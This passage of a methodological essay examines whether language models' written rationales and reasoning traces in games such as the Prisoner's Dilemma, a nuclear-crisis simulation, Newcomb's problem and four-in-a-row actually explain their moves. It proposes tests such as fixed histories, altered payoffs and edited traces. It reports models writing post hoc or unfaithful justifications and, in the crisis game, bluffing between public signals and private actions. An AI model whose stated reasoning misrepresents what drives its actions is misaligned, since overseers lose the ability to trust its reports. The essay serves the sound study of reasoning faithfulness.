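| Both combined | No | 100 | 76 | 76% |

Most of the rationales that mention the opponent come from rounds in which the model had just been betrayed. An evaluator who saw only the gap of 42 percentage points between the last two rows might instead conclude that thinking about the opponent makes the model suspicious.

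The opponent's last move cannot explain Payne and Alloui-Cros's correlation in quite this way, because their models mentioned the opponent slightly less after a defection. Gemini's rate of opponent modelling fell from 78.5% after cooperation to 70.2% after defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this drop precipitous and treat it as further evidence that the rationales are not post hoc. But a model that writes its reasons after choosing its move can also see the history, so its text could change after a defection too.

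Opening moves are a more likely confounder. The first round has no history to discuss, so a model that usually opens with C would cooperate more often in rationales that do not model the opponent. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, it lasts 1.33 rounds on average, and about three in four moves are opening moves. In the tournament with that setting, Gemini did not model its opponent in 103 of 147 rationales. The researchers interpreted this as a sensible loss of interest in opponents it would hardly meet again, but the lack of history alone would produce about the same number.

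The mix of histories can also distort comparisons between tournaments. GPT-4o-mini cooperated in 87.1% of its moves at 25% and 95.7% at 75%, and Payne and Alloui-Cros write that its cooperation "skyrocketed". But after cooperating with an opponent that defected, it cooperated again 18.5% of the time at 25% and 16.7% at 75%. It seems to have responded to betrayal in much the same way in both tournaments, but to have faced it less often at 75%.

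### Comparing rationales within identical histories

An evaluator can remove this kind of confounding by fixing the whole prompt, including every earlier move, and running it perhaps 200 times. Someone who cannot see the moves should label each rationale by whether it mentions the opponent. The evaluator can then compare how often the model cooperated in each group.

Matching only the last move is not enough, because an opponent that has defected once in ten rounds is very different from one that has defected nine times, even if both defected in the last round.

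The evaluator can repeat this for several histories and average the differences. If w(h) is the weight given to history h, and the weights add up to 1, the average is

Σ w(h) × [P(C | mention, h) − P(C | no mention, h)]

In the invented example, the difference is 0.90 − 0.90 after cooperation and 0.20 − 0.20 after defection, so the average is zero whatever the weights. Some histories will be useless here because the model always mentions the opponent or always makes the same move after them.

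If a difference remains, the history cannot be the cause. The rationale may influence the move, or the model may already lean towards D on some runs and write about the opponent for that reason. We can't distinguish these explanations without editing the rationale.

### Mistakes that carry through to the move

Payne and Alloui-Cros also point to cases where a mistake in the rationale matches an unusual move. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini wrote that the match had "an expected duration of 4 rounds". The correct figure is 1/0.75, or 1.33. Gemini seems to have calculated 1/0.25, as if 75% were the chance of continuing. It then cooperated, although it defected in the other 145 moves from that tournament whose coded rationales mentioned the horizon.

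This is better evidence than the order of writing, because the wrong match length supports the odd move. If the expected length were 4 rounds, cooperating against Grim Trigger would earn an average of 12 points and defecting would earn 8. At the true expected length, defecting earns more, so the mistake would not have helped justify a decision already made to defect.

Gemini may instead have been repeating a textbook answer and produced a number to suit it, since the same rationale praises Tit for Tat as "highly effective" in repeated games. Or it may have misread the 75% in the prompt, and the misreading may then have affected both the text and the move. In that case, the rationale would be faithful about why Gemini cooperated, but Gemini would not have decided by writing it. It would help to know how many of the 145 rationales for defecting contained the same mistake, because if several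 did, the wrong number would look much less important.

Payne and Alloui-Cros's other example is weaker. An OpenAI model wrote that both players had cooperated in all four rounds so far, although its opponent had defected in the fourth, and it then cooperated. They argue that a model deciding from the actual history would probably have defected. But in their coded sample, OpenAI's models cooperated after roughly 36% of defections, so the error about the fourth round isn't needed to explain this move.

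Mistakes in rationales are most useful as evidence when the evaluator can count them. If a model gets the length of the match wrong in 30 of 200 runs of the same prompt and cooperates mainly in those 30, the link is unlikely to be a coincidence. A single striking case is weaker evidence because it is easy to find one among 32,000 rationales.

### Nuclear crises and a required consistency statement

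In a later project, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) split each decision into stages so that the model would write some of its reasoning before choosing. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 actions, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, not the scores.

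Each turn had three phases:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and gave its reasons and level of confidence.
3. **Decision.** It chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, and wrote a consistency statement and a private rationale.

The software passed each phase's text verbatim to the next, so an evaluator can compare the action with a forecast the model had already made. The forecast could still reflect an earlier leaning; for example, a model inclined to hold back might predict a mild opponent to justify doing so.

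Payne gives some evidence that the reasoning informed the actions. For example, the models that forecast more accurately won more often. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average and it won 67% of its games, while Gemini's were off by 149 points and it won 33%. GPT-5.2 was in between on both measures. But three models would line up this way by chance one time in six, and a more capable model might forecast and play better without using its written forecasts to choose its moves.

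GPT-5.2's actions followed its written reasoning much more closely in games with a deadline than in games without one. Without a deadline, it wrote that its position was getting worse but kept choosing restraint, and it lost every game against the other models. Under a deadline, it escalated sharply when it wrote that the alternative was certain defeat. The median of its highest escalation level per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Its most extreme choices were 950 and 725, and simulated accidents raised both to 1,000, so the two all-out nuclear wars attributed to it are not evidence of its reasons for choosing that level.

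Payne describes the gap between reasoning and action but does not measure it. The deadlines also came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios.

The gap between GPT-5.2's stated reasons and its play may have been small. In one game without a deadline, it gave its objective as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". Restraint follows fairly well from that objective, even in a losing position. A deadline that makes restraint equivalent to defeat could change the best action even if the model weighs its aims the same way. GPT-5.2's reasoning looks disconnected from its actions mainly if the evaluator assumes that it cared only about winning.

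The consistency statement was supposed to connect the forecast with the action. If the model chose an action below the level it expected from its opponent, it had to explain why this was "strategically optimal". If it acted at or above that level, it had to explain why it accepted the risk. Payne says the requirement reinforces the connection between the model's thinking and its action. That may improve play, but it makes the statement a poor measure of whether the connection already existed.

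The model is instructed to explain why its action makes sense, whichever action it chose, not to say whether the action is consistent with its forecast. A capable model will therefore nearly always produce a statement that reconciles the two. Payne lists the action first, then the consistency statement and then the private rationale. If the models wrote them in that order, both explanations came after the choice, and the argument that a rationale precedes the move would not apply to them.

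An evaluator could test the effect of requiring the model to explain its actions by running the same positions with and without the requirement. Suppose the model acts above its forecast in 40 of 100 runs without the requirement and in 20 of 100 with it. The requirement has changed how the model plays, perhaps because the model prefers actions it can easily defend. If the figure stays at 40, the requirement has probably only added an explanation. In either case, someone other than the model should judge whether the action follows from the forecast.

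Payne also reports that public signals matched actions about 50% of the time for Gemini and 72–75% of the time for the other two models. These figures measure bluffing, not whether the models acted on their private reasons.

### Whether moves confirm a reasoning style

Some researchers label a model's whole way of reasoning instead of single themes. In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Jia, Yuan and colleagues did this for three models that had done well in the paper's games. They collected full or summarised reasoning traces. Coders then classified each trace with a fixed set of criteria, without knowing which model had written it.

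OpenAI's o1 consistently used maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case. One of its traces included the plan to "select the row that maximizes our minimum payoff". OpenAI's o3-mini usually predicted the opponent's move and responded to it, but sometimes fell back on maximin under uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 tended to assume that the opponent would pursue its own payoff and not try to hurt anyone.

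Hiding the model's name was a good precaution. Several coders also labelled some of the same traces, but the paper does not report how often they agreed. The traces often included the chosen move, which could have influenced the coders. To confirm a style independently, an evaluator needs games in which different styles lead to different moves.

Choices in the basic Prisoner's Dilemma cannot distinguish a maximin player from one who responds to a prediction of the other player's move, because both defect. The maximin player defects because the worst payoff from defecting is 1, while the worst from cooperating is 0. The player who responds to a prediction defects because defecting is dominant, so it gives a higher payoff whatever the prediction is.

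The stag hunt is more useful. In this game, two players do best if they both take a risk on cooperating, but each also has a safe option. In the versions that Jia and colleagues used, a player who cooperates gets R points if the other player cooperates too and 0 otherwise. The safe option pays 7 if the other player cooperates and 5 if not. Maximin always picks the safe option, because its worst case is 5. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability q should cooperate if

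Rq > 7q + 5(1 − q), which means q > 5 / (R − 2)

| Version of the game | R for the first player | Maximin choice | Belief needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | Safe | Above 83% |
| Asymmetric | 12 | Safe | Above 50% |
| High payoff | 20 | Safe | Above 28% |

In the baseline game, a safe move is weak evidence for maximin, since anyone less than 83% confident that the other player will cooperate would make it too. The high-payoff game is a much better test, because a model that plays safe there is either using something like maximin or is very pessimistic about its opponent. A model that is 60% confident of cooperation in all three games would play safe in the baseline game and cooperate in the other two.

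The study's main measure cannot settle the question. For each model and game, Jia and colleagues used 30 moves to estimate τ, the average number of steps in a player's reasoning about what others will do. The estimate assumes that players form beliefs about their opponents and tend to choose moves with higher expected payoffs. A maximin player ignores such beliefs, but the method would still give it a value of τ.

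Correctly identifying a model's strategy may not be enough to predict its move. In the baseline competitive game, two of the first player's three options have the same worst case, −5. When asked to reason step by step, Claude 3 Opus broke this tie by picking the option with the higher best case. GPT-4o, playing the other side, faced a similar tie and picked the option with the higher average. Both had used maximin, which means choosing the option with the best worst case, but an evaluator who knew only that could not have predicted which of the tied options either model would pick.

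A fairer test would have coders read o1's traces from the baseline stag hunt and write down the moves they predict in the other two versions before anyone looks at its actual moves. If o1 uses maximin, it should keep choosing the safe option when the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 8 to 20.

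## Changing the game to separate rules that agree on the move

If a rationale describes how a model chooses its moves, it should also predict what the model will do when the game changes. An evaluator can test this in four steps:

1. Rewrite the rationale as an explicit rule that gives a move in any version of the game.
2. Work out which moves the rule predicts in altered games.
3. Find a rival rule that fits the original move but predicts a different move in at least one altered game.
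4. Run the original and altered games many times each and compare the results with both sets of predictions.

The third step is easy to skip. When a model keeps cooperating after the game is changed, this supports its stated reason only if it would have stopped under some plausible rival rule.

A model that writes "I'm playing a copy of myself, so I'll cooperate" may cooperate with anything it takes to be itself, or with any player whose choices tend to match its own. Researchers can separate these rules by having the model play a stranger whose choices match its own. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that they cooperated as much with such a stranger as with a copy. Their cooperation apparently depended on whether the choices matched, rather than on who the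 other player was.

The method also works outside games. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in a model's responses, propose a cause, and test it by editing the prompt. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but it didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 runs.

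Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if the change was at most 15 points. They treated only the measured rates as ground truth, not the agent's written explanations, because many of the compelling explanations were probably wrong in part or missed an important cause. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, which is a good rule for games too.

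### Two rules behind "we are similar, so I cooperate"

Suppose a model plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt describes the opponent as similar to it, and the model writes "we are similar, so I cooperate". To turn this into a rule, let p be the probability that the opponent makes the same move as the model.

The rule still needs an assumption about what the opponent does the rest of the time. If a non-matching opponent does the opposite of whatever the model does, then cooperating earns 3 points with probability p and otherwise 0, for an average of 3p. Defecting earns 1 with probability p and otherwise 5, for an average of 5 − 4p. Cooperation pays if

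3p > 5 − 4p, which means p > 5/7, or about 0.71

If a non-matching opponent always defects, cooperating still earns 3p, but defecting now earns 1 point whether or not the opponent matches. Cooperation pays if

3p > 1, which means p > 1/3, or about 0.33

The same sentence therefore describes two rules with very different switching points. Both recommend cooperation at 90% similarity, but only the second recommends it at 50%, so an evaluator who tests only the 90% case can't tell them apart.

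In intermediate cases, a non-matching opponent cooperates with probability q whatever the model does, and the switching point is (1 + q)/(3 + q), which rises from 0.33 when q is 0 to 0.5 when q is 1. A score of 60% would separate all these rules from the one on which the opponent does the opposite of what the model does.

Mayne and colleagues warn that stated reasons can have this kind of gap. In an example they take from earlier work, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. An observer who doesn't know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs can't use that reason to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a bill. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the missing belief is about the opponent that doesn't match. An evaluator can ask the model to state that belief, or can write it into the rules of the game.

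### Nine models and a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models that another agent's decision-making was X% similar to theirs, varying X from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. They called the moves A0 and A1 and asked the models for a percentage chance of playing each. They collected 10 samples for each decision.

The wording took several attempts. An early version read only "you are X% similar to your opponent", and the models interpreted this in at least three ways, as similarity in style or values, the chance that the two players' answers would agree, or the chance that both players drew their answers from the same distribution. The final version specified similarity in how the two agents "reason and come to conclusions when facing the same strategic problem", but still didn't specify what a non-matching agent would do.

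An evaluator has to check the payoffs before comparing the results with any threshold. Kundu and colleagues used 2 points for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defector, instead of 3 and 5. They also ran two versions with larger gains from cooperation. The table gives the similarity above which cooperation has a higher expected payoff than defection.

| Both cooperate / lone cooperator / lone defector / both defect | If a non-matching opponent defects | If it does the opposite |
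|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 / 5 / 1 (the usual payoffs) | 33% | 71% |
| 2 / 0 / 3 / 1 (main experiment) | 50% | 75% |
| 5 / 0 / 6 / 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 / 0 / 11 / 1 | 10% | 55% |

A reader who applied the 33% from the usual payoffs to the main experiment would wrongly conclude that a model defecting at 40% there had ignored its own reasoning.

In the main experiment, six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. This makes the two rules hard to tell apart, because a model that reaches full cooperation at 80% could be using the higher threshold, or using the lower one but still sometimes defecting just above it.

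Games with larger gains from cooperation separate the two assumptions better. In those games, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost all the time once the score reached 10–30%. Their moves fit the assumption that a non-matching opponent defects. If they had assumed that it does the opposite of what they do, they should have defected until the score reached at least 55%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't change the threshold for cooperating under either assumption, and it made no real difference to the models' choices.

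Some reasoning traces contain the rule explicitly. At 40% similarity, Qwen 3.5 27B assumed that a non-matching opponent would defect, calculated 0.8 points for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting, derived a 50% threshold for cooperating, and defected. This rationale is close to ideal for the purpose because it predicts a move at every similarity score and for any payoffs. Unfortunately, the researchers didn't include Qwen in the games with larger gains.

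GPT-5.4 mini's reasons also led to clear predictions. It wrote that defection was dominant and that a player who reasoned the same way would see this too. If it followed that rule, neither the score nor the larger gains should change its move, and it did defect at every score in all of these games.

The researchers also had an LLM check each trace for 17 justifications. Maximising one's own payoff was an important consideration in every model's traces. "Superrationality", the idea that players in the same position will probably reach the same decision, became more common as the score rose and appeared in up to 96% of traces. Concern for the players' combined payoff was mostly absent. So the models that cooperated wrote as though they did so to earn points for themselves, which is consistent with how they responded to the payoffs. But none of the 17 categories covers predictions about a non-matching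 opponent, so the coding can't show which threshold a model was using.

The rule gives no prediction exactly at a threshold. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated that the two moves earned the same on average, then cooperated in one run and defected in another. An evaluator should choose similarity scores well above or below the threshold.

### Where the similarity rule fails

Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most, 70% of the time, when the similarity score was 80%, and its cooperation fell to zero as the score rose towards 100%. There were only ten samples per score, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance. No rule under which similarity makes cooperation more worthwhile would predict this fall.

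A possible explanation from the traces is that Haiku interpreted similarity in two ways. In one run at 80%, it calculated 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. This calculation assumes that an opponent that doesn't match does the opposite, so cooperating scores higher above 75%, and at 100% it gets 2 points against 1 for defecting. At 100%, however, Haiku wrote that both players would defect, since they reason identically and defection is dominant. It had used that argument in some runs at 80% too, but the argument seems to have replaced the calculation when the players were almost identical. An evaluator who saw only the first trace would have wrongly predicted, with some confidence, that Haiku would cooperate at 100%.

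The researchers also replaced "70% similar" with "30% different", which leaves every calculation unchanged. Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, but Haiku now defected at every score, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%. Gemma had followed the threshold rule well when the payoffs changed, but its rule evidently also depended on the word "similar".

Another check is to test the rule in a different game with the same threshold as the main experiment. In the study's public goods game, each of three players can contribute a point, and every contribution returns half a point to each player. If each of the others matches the model with probability b and otherwise contributes nothing, the model gives up 1 point by contributing and gets back 0.5 + b on average, so it gains when b is above 0.5. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when b was 60% or more. DeepSeek's cooperation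 rate never rose above 42%, and Gemma cooperated only when b was 100%, also at a rate of no more than 42%. DeepSeek and Gemma may have applied the same idea but miscalculated with two opponents. Either way, an evaluator who relied on their rationales in the Prisoner's Dilemma would have been misled about how they play this game.

Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that someone had computed a similarity score but that it was unavailable. This doesn't quite refute the threshold rule, because a model might guess that the score was high. A guess of 50% would leave it indifferent at these payoffs. An evaluator could raise the payoff for mutual defection so that a guess near 50% is clearly too low to justify cooperating. With 3 points for mutual cooperation, 5 for a lone defector and 2 for mutual defection, cooperating is the better choice only if the score is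 above 67%, even if a non-matching opponent defects. A model that still cooperated would have to be assuming a high score or responding to the mere mention of similarity.

In some versions, the prompt explained that the score measured agreement between two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls generated by an outside process, so it gave no information about how the other agent decides. Gemini and Haiku still cooperated more as the score rose. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as uninformative, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%.

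The prompt template then stated that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to the model's, so a model that accepted this statement would have had a reason to cooperate. But the prompt also instructed models to think hard about how important the benchmark was. A cleaner test would report the coin tosses and omit the claim about decision-making.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

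Philosophers have long disputed whether similarity is a reason to cooperate at all, usually through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains $1,000. A second, closed box contains either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A highly accurate predictor has already put the $1 million in the closed box if it predicted one-boxing, or left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing.

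*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) recounts Nozick's argument that there are two seemingly valid ways to reason about this. A player who takes both boxes will probably find the closed box empty, which favours taking only the closed box. But the money is already in the box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

Evidential decision theory follows the first argument. It evaluates a move by what the player should expect on learning that they had made it. Causal decision theory follows the second and counts only what the move brings about. If s stands for the facts that the move can't affect, such as what is in the box, the two theories calculate the value of a move a as

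evidential: Σ P(s | a) × payoff(a, s)

causal: Σ P(s) × payoff(a, s)

Evidential and causal value differ only in whether the probability of a state s depends on the move. In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential value of one-boxing is $990,000 and that of two-boxing is $11,000. The causal value of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing, whatever the player believes the box contains.

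The Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent has the same structure, with the opponent's move in place of the contents of the box. The similarity thresholds above all come from evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist who sees similarity as only a correlation defects even at 100% similarity, as GPT-5.4 mini did.

Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues started the systematic testing of language models on such problems in 2024, with *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*. Some of its questions test whether a model can work out what each theory recommends, and others test which recommendation the model agrees with. More capable models one-boxed more often. Separating the two kinds of question helps anyone predicting moves from a rationale, because a model that endorses evidential theory but can't apply it will make moves the theory doesn't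 predict.

### Cutting the large prize to $1,001

With $1 million at stake, one-boxing doesn't reveal much about a model's reasons. Brian Tomasik, commenting on a survey of people's answers, pointed out that someone unsure which theory is right might one-box because they would gain much more if the evidential theory is correct. He suggested cutting the large prize to $1,001.

*Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blog post from early 2026, tried this on chatbots that had all chosen one box in the standard problem. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two boxes when asked whether the smaller prize would change their answer.

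DeepSeek wrote out its calculation. It assumed a predictor that is right 99% of the time:

one box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

It switched to two boxes and reported 95% confidence. Grok made the same calculation, got about $990 and $1,010, and stayed with one box.

DeepSeek and Grok wrote the same figures but gave opposite answers. DeepSeek's answer follows from the figures if it was choosing the larger average, but an evaluator who had read only Grok's arithmetic would have predicted Grok's choice wrongly. Either another consideration outweighed the arithmetic for Grok, or Grok was repeating its earlier answer.

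The post takes Grok's consistency as a sign of principle, and suggests that a model that switches was probably never reasoning from one. That seems wrong to me

 as a general inference, because a strict follower of evidential theory ought to switch.

At 99% accuracy, both theories recommend two boxes when the prize is $1,001. Evidential theory favours one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Claude, which also stayed with one box, described the predictor as reliable and compared $1,001 with $1,000, which is the right comparison if the predictor never errs. The models may have disagreed about the predictor's accuracy rather than about decision theory.

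The author admits that the test has other weaknesses. The main one is that the results come from single chats, and repeating the questions produced noticeably different confidence figures. The author also asked for "personal" answers, which may have affected the replies, and used logged-in accounts for two of the models, though anonymous chats gave about the same results. Each model had already chosen one box when it got the question about $1,001 in the same conversation, which could have made a consistent answer more likely.

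A better version would state the predictor's accuracy and start a new chat for every question. If the accuracy is r and the large prize is M dollars, evidential theory recommends one box when

rM > 1,000 + (1 − r)M, which means r > 1/2 + 500/M

If the predictor is 80% accurate, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box when the prize is $2,000 and both boxes when it is $1,500. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes in each case, while a fixed habit of one-boxing would lead the model to take one box each time. An evaluator could run each version 100 times and see which pattern the model's choices match.

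### Training Kimi to defect against its twin

Asking a model which theory it accepts would be much quicker than changing the game, if its answer were good evidence of how it plays. The 2026 research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* shows that training on moves can change the answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that score well.

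The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a one-off dilemma against another instance of the same model. In one, two stallholders each choose whether to hold or slash their prices. The basic version uses the payoffs from Kundu and colleagues' main experiment, with one point subtracted from each. Kimi answered every prompt 16 times per training step, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15.

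Under this scoring, if 90% of the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer averages 0.8 points and a defecting one averages 1.8. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though every answer scores 0 once they all defect. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied this kind of problem theoretically in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). According to the note, they proved that certain learning methods can only settle on behaviour that fits causal theory.

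After training, Kimi's opinions unexpectedly shifted toward causal decision theory. When the researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named causal theory 3.4 times as often as before training. On the 130 opinion questions in Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and 2 moved the other way. Most of the 24 were not about playing against a copy.

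Training that scored only the moves also changed the endorsements, which is some evidence that the two are connected. But Kimi reasoned in writing before each move, and the training reinforced the whole response, so arguments such as "defection is dominant" became more likely along with the defections they led to. Kimi may have learned to write causal arguments more often without learning a general rule that it would follow in unfamiliar games.

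Kimi's opinions also depended on the question. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20 runs that cooperating with a twin is irrational, up from none. But it never agreed that LessWrong, a forum where many people favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in this situation. It tended to reason its way to the forum's view instead. These two questions could have led an evaluator to opposite conclusions about Kimi.

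Even a sincere and stable endorsement might not predict a move. The note points out that evidential theory can recommend either move against a twin, depending on what the model believes about itself. A model that is sure both copies will do the same thing should cooperate. But if it thinks each copy cooperates with the same fixed probability, and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, then the chance that its twin cooperates is only 2/3 given that it cooperates itself, and 1/3 given that it defects. Cooperating then earns an average of 1/3 of a point and defecting earns 2/3, so evidential theory recommends defection.

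Kimi's reasoning before training also hints at a third explanation. One trace includes the remark that many such puzzles "are designed to elicit this cooperation when the opponent is a copy". A model that cooperates for that reason might do so whatever the payoffs are. To test this, an evaluator would have to change the cues about the test's author while keeping the payoffs fixed.

### Many rules fit the same moves

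Suppose a model is tested at eleven similarity scores, and it defects at every score up to 50% and cooperates at 60% and above. The rules "cooperate above 50%", "cooperate above 57%" and "cooperate if doing so gains more than a tenth of a point" could all fit these results. A test at 55% or with different payoffs would eliminate some of these rules, but however many games the evaluator adds, more than one rule will fit all the moves. Likewise, when researchers fit search models to a player's moves, more than one model will fit them all.

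An evaluator can still favour a rule that gave risky predictions in advance over one adjusted afterwards to fit the results. For instance, the calculation behind Qwen's 50% threshold puts the switch at 20% when each player gets 5 points for mutual cooperation and a lone defector gets 6. If Qwen did switch there, few other simple rules would explain both results. But Qwen might have chosen the same moves without writing the calculation down, and changing the game can't show whether it needed the text.

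## Editing the reasoning text to see whether the move changes

An evaluator can test whether a model's move depends on its written reasons by editing them and letting the model finish. Suppose a model is playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and its reasoning trace includes "my opponent has cooperated in every round". The evaluator keeps the prompt fixed, deletes that sentence, gives the rest of the trace back to the model as if the model had just written it, and records the move. If the sentence affected the move, deleting it should change how often the model cooperates.

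Researchers call this way of starting a model's response prefilling. The companies behind closed frontier models do not allow it for reasoning traces (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*), so most of the evidence comes from models that anyone can download.

### Measuring the effect against chance

Some moves will change even if the edit has no effect, because a model can choose different moves on different runs. If it plays C with probability p after a given trace, two runs will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% at p = 0.9. An evaluator who deleted a sentence and saw 18% of moves change might wrongly conclude that the sentence mattered.

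The control is to rerun the unedited trace as many times as the edited one and compare the two rates:

effect = P(C | original trace) − P(C | edited trace)

If the model cooperates in 180 of 200 runs with the original trace and 176 of 200 with the edited one, the difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. If it cooperates in only 110 of the edited runs, the edited sentence influenced its move.

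Most traces end with a conclusion such as "so I will cooperate", and a model that has just written this will nearly always output C. The evaluator should therefore remove the conclusion from both the original and edited traces, or it will hide the effect of the reasoning before it. As a control, it also helps to delete an unrelated passage of the same length, since any cut might change the move.

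The evaluator also has to decide whether the model may write more before it moves. Making it move at once measures the effect of the text that remains. Letting it continue also captures how the deletion affects what it writes next, but the model may write the deleted sentence again. Lanham and colleagues' early experiments, which cut reasoning short or added mistakes to it, involved this choice.

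### Search trees in four-in-a-row

Board games suit this kind of test because a player's reasoning has a clear structure. A player considers a move, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on. These form a search tree, with the candidate moves at depth 1 and the opponent's replies at depth 2.

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which 27 models played a version of four-in-a-row. Players take turns filling any empty square on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers collected 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, and used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a search tree.

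GPT-5's trees were checked against 140 that a person had transcribed by hand. Of these, 75% matched exactly, and the rest typically differed by one move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth 1 but 84% at depth 4. It added about as many deep moves as it missed, so its trees weren't systematically too shallow.

The researchers then compared several rules for choosing a move from the tree. Each rule uses h(s), a score for position s based on features such as each side's threats. The full-tree rule works backwards from the last positions the model wrote about:

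- V(s) = h(s) if the tree stops at s
- V(s) = the highest V among the next positions if the model is to move
- V(s) = the lowest V among the next positions if the opponent is to move

The myopic rule scores only the position right after each candidate move, so V(s) = h(s) and the replies make no difference. The discounted rule mixes the two with a weight γ between 0 and 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (the highest or lowest V among the next positions)

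At γ = 0 this is the myopic rule and at γ = 1 the full-tree rule.

Suppose a trace discusses two moves. Move A looks worth 2, but the opponent's best reply makes it −5. Move B looks worth 1, and the best reply makes it 0.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | −5 | 0 | B |
| Myopic | 2 | 1 | A |
| Discounted | 2 − 7γ | 1 − γ | A if γ is below 1/6, B if it is above |

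The trace contains both replies whichever rule the model follows, so an evaluator who only read the trace might assume the model had taken them into account.

Real choices are noisy, so the researchers made the probability of each move proportional to exp(V). In the example, a myopic player picks A 73% of the time and a full-tree player less than 1% of the time. If the model picks A, that is therefore strong evidence for the myopic rule. Picking B is weaker evidence for full search, because a myopic player would also pick B 27% of the time.

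The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for every LLM with enough usable traces. On turns where only one rule predicted the actual move, it was the myopic rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues found in an earlier study of human players that a tree-search rule consistently predicted moves better than the myopic rule.

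This is strong evidence that the models don't choose by working back through the trees they write, but it depends on h, a scoring function that researchers developed to describe human players. If its scores for positions several moves ahead are wrong, working back from them adds noise, and the full-tree rule could do badly even for a model that uses its lookahead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other features might describe LLMs better. One way to check would be to replace h with the verdicts that the models write about deep positions.

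They also found that rules using the tree beat a rule that ignored it and considered every legal move. That comparison is weaker evidence about whether the trace affects the move, because the researchers left out turns in which the chosen move was missing from the tree. A rule restricted to the tree therefore always picked from a shorter list that included the right answer.

### Removing branches from the trace

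To test cause and effect, Chen and colleagues edited the traces. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph by its role, the candidate move it belonged to and the depth of the moves it discussed. The researchers removed the paragraphs announcing the final decision, and then also removed either the whole branch about the chosen move or the largest branch about a move the model had rejected. Next they restored the branch's paragraphs by depth. The model had to answer straight away, without random sampling. These are the shares of moves that changed for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking:

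| Text removed | Branch of the chosen move | Largest rejected branch |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision and whole branch | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| The same, with depth-1 paragraphs restored | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| The same, with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7% | 1.7% |

As a baseline, removing only the final decision changed 2.1% of moves. The branch about the chosen move therefore affected which move the model made, and the paragraphs about that move's immediate consequences were enough to undo nearly all of the effect of removing the branch.

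In the other 68% of cases, though, the model made the same move after its whole discussion of that move was deleted, so for most of these moves it didn't need its written argument. It still had the board in the prompt and the opening paragraphs of its reasoning, which describe the board and scan for threats.

The test can also miss deep search. Suppose a trace reads "if I play A, they take the corner and win", and a separate paragraph then reads "A is bad". The second paragraph mentions only A, so it counts as depth 1 and the test puts it back first. The model may then avoid A because of that verdict, which it reached by looking ahead. Putting back the deeper text would then have no effect on the final choice, even though that text shaped the verdict.

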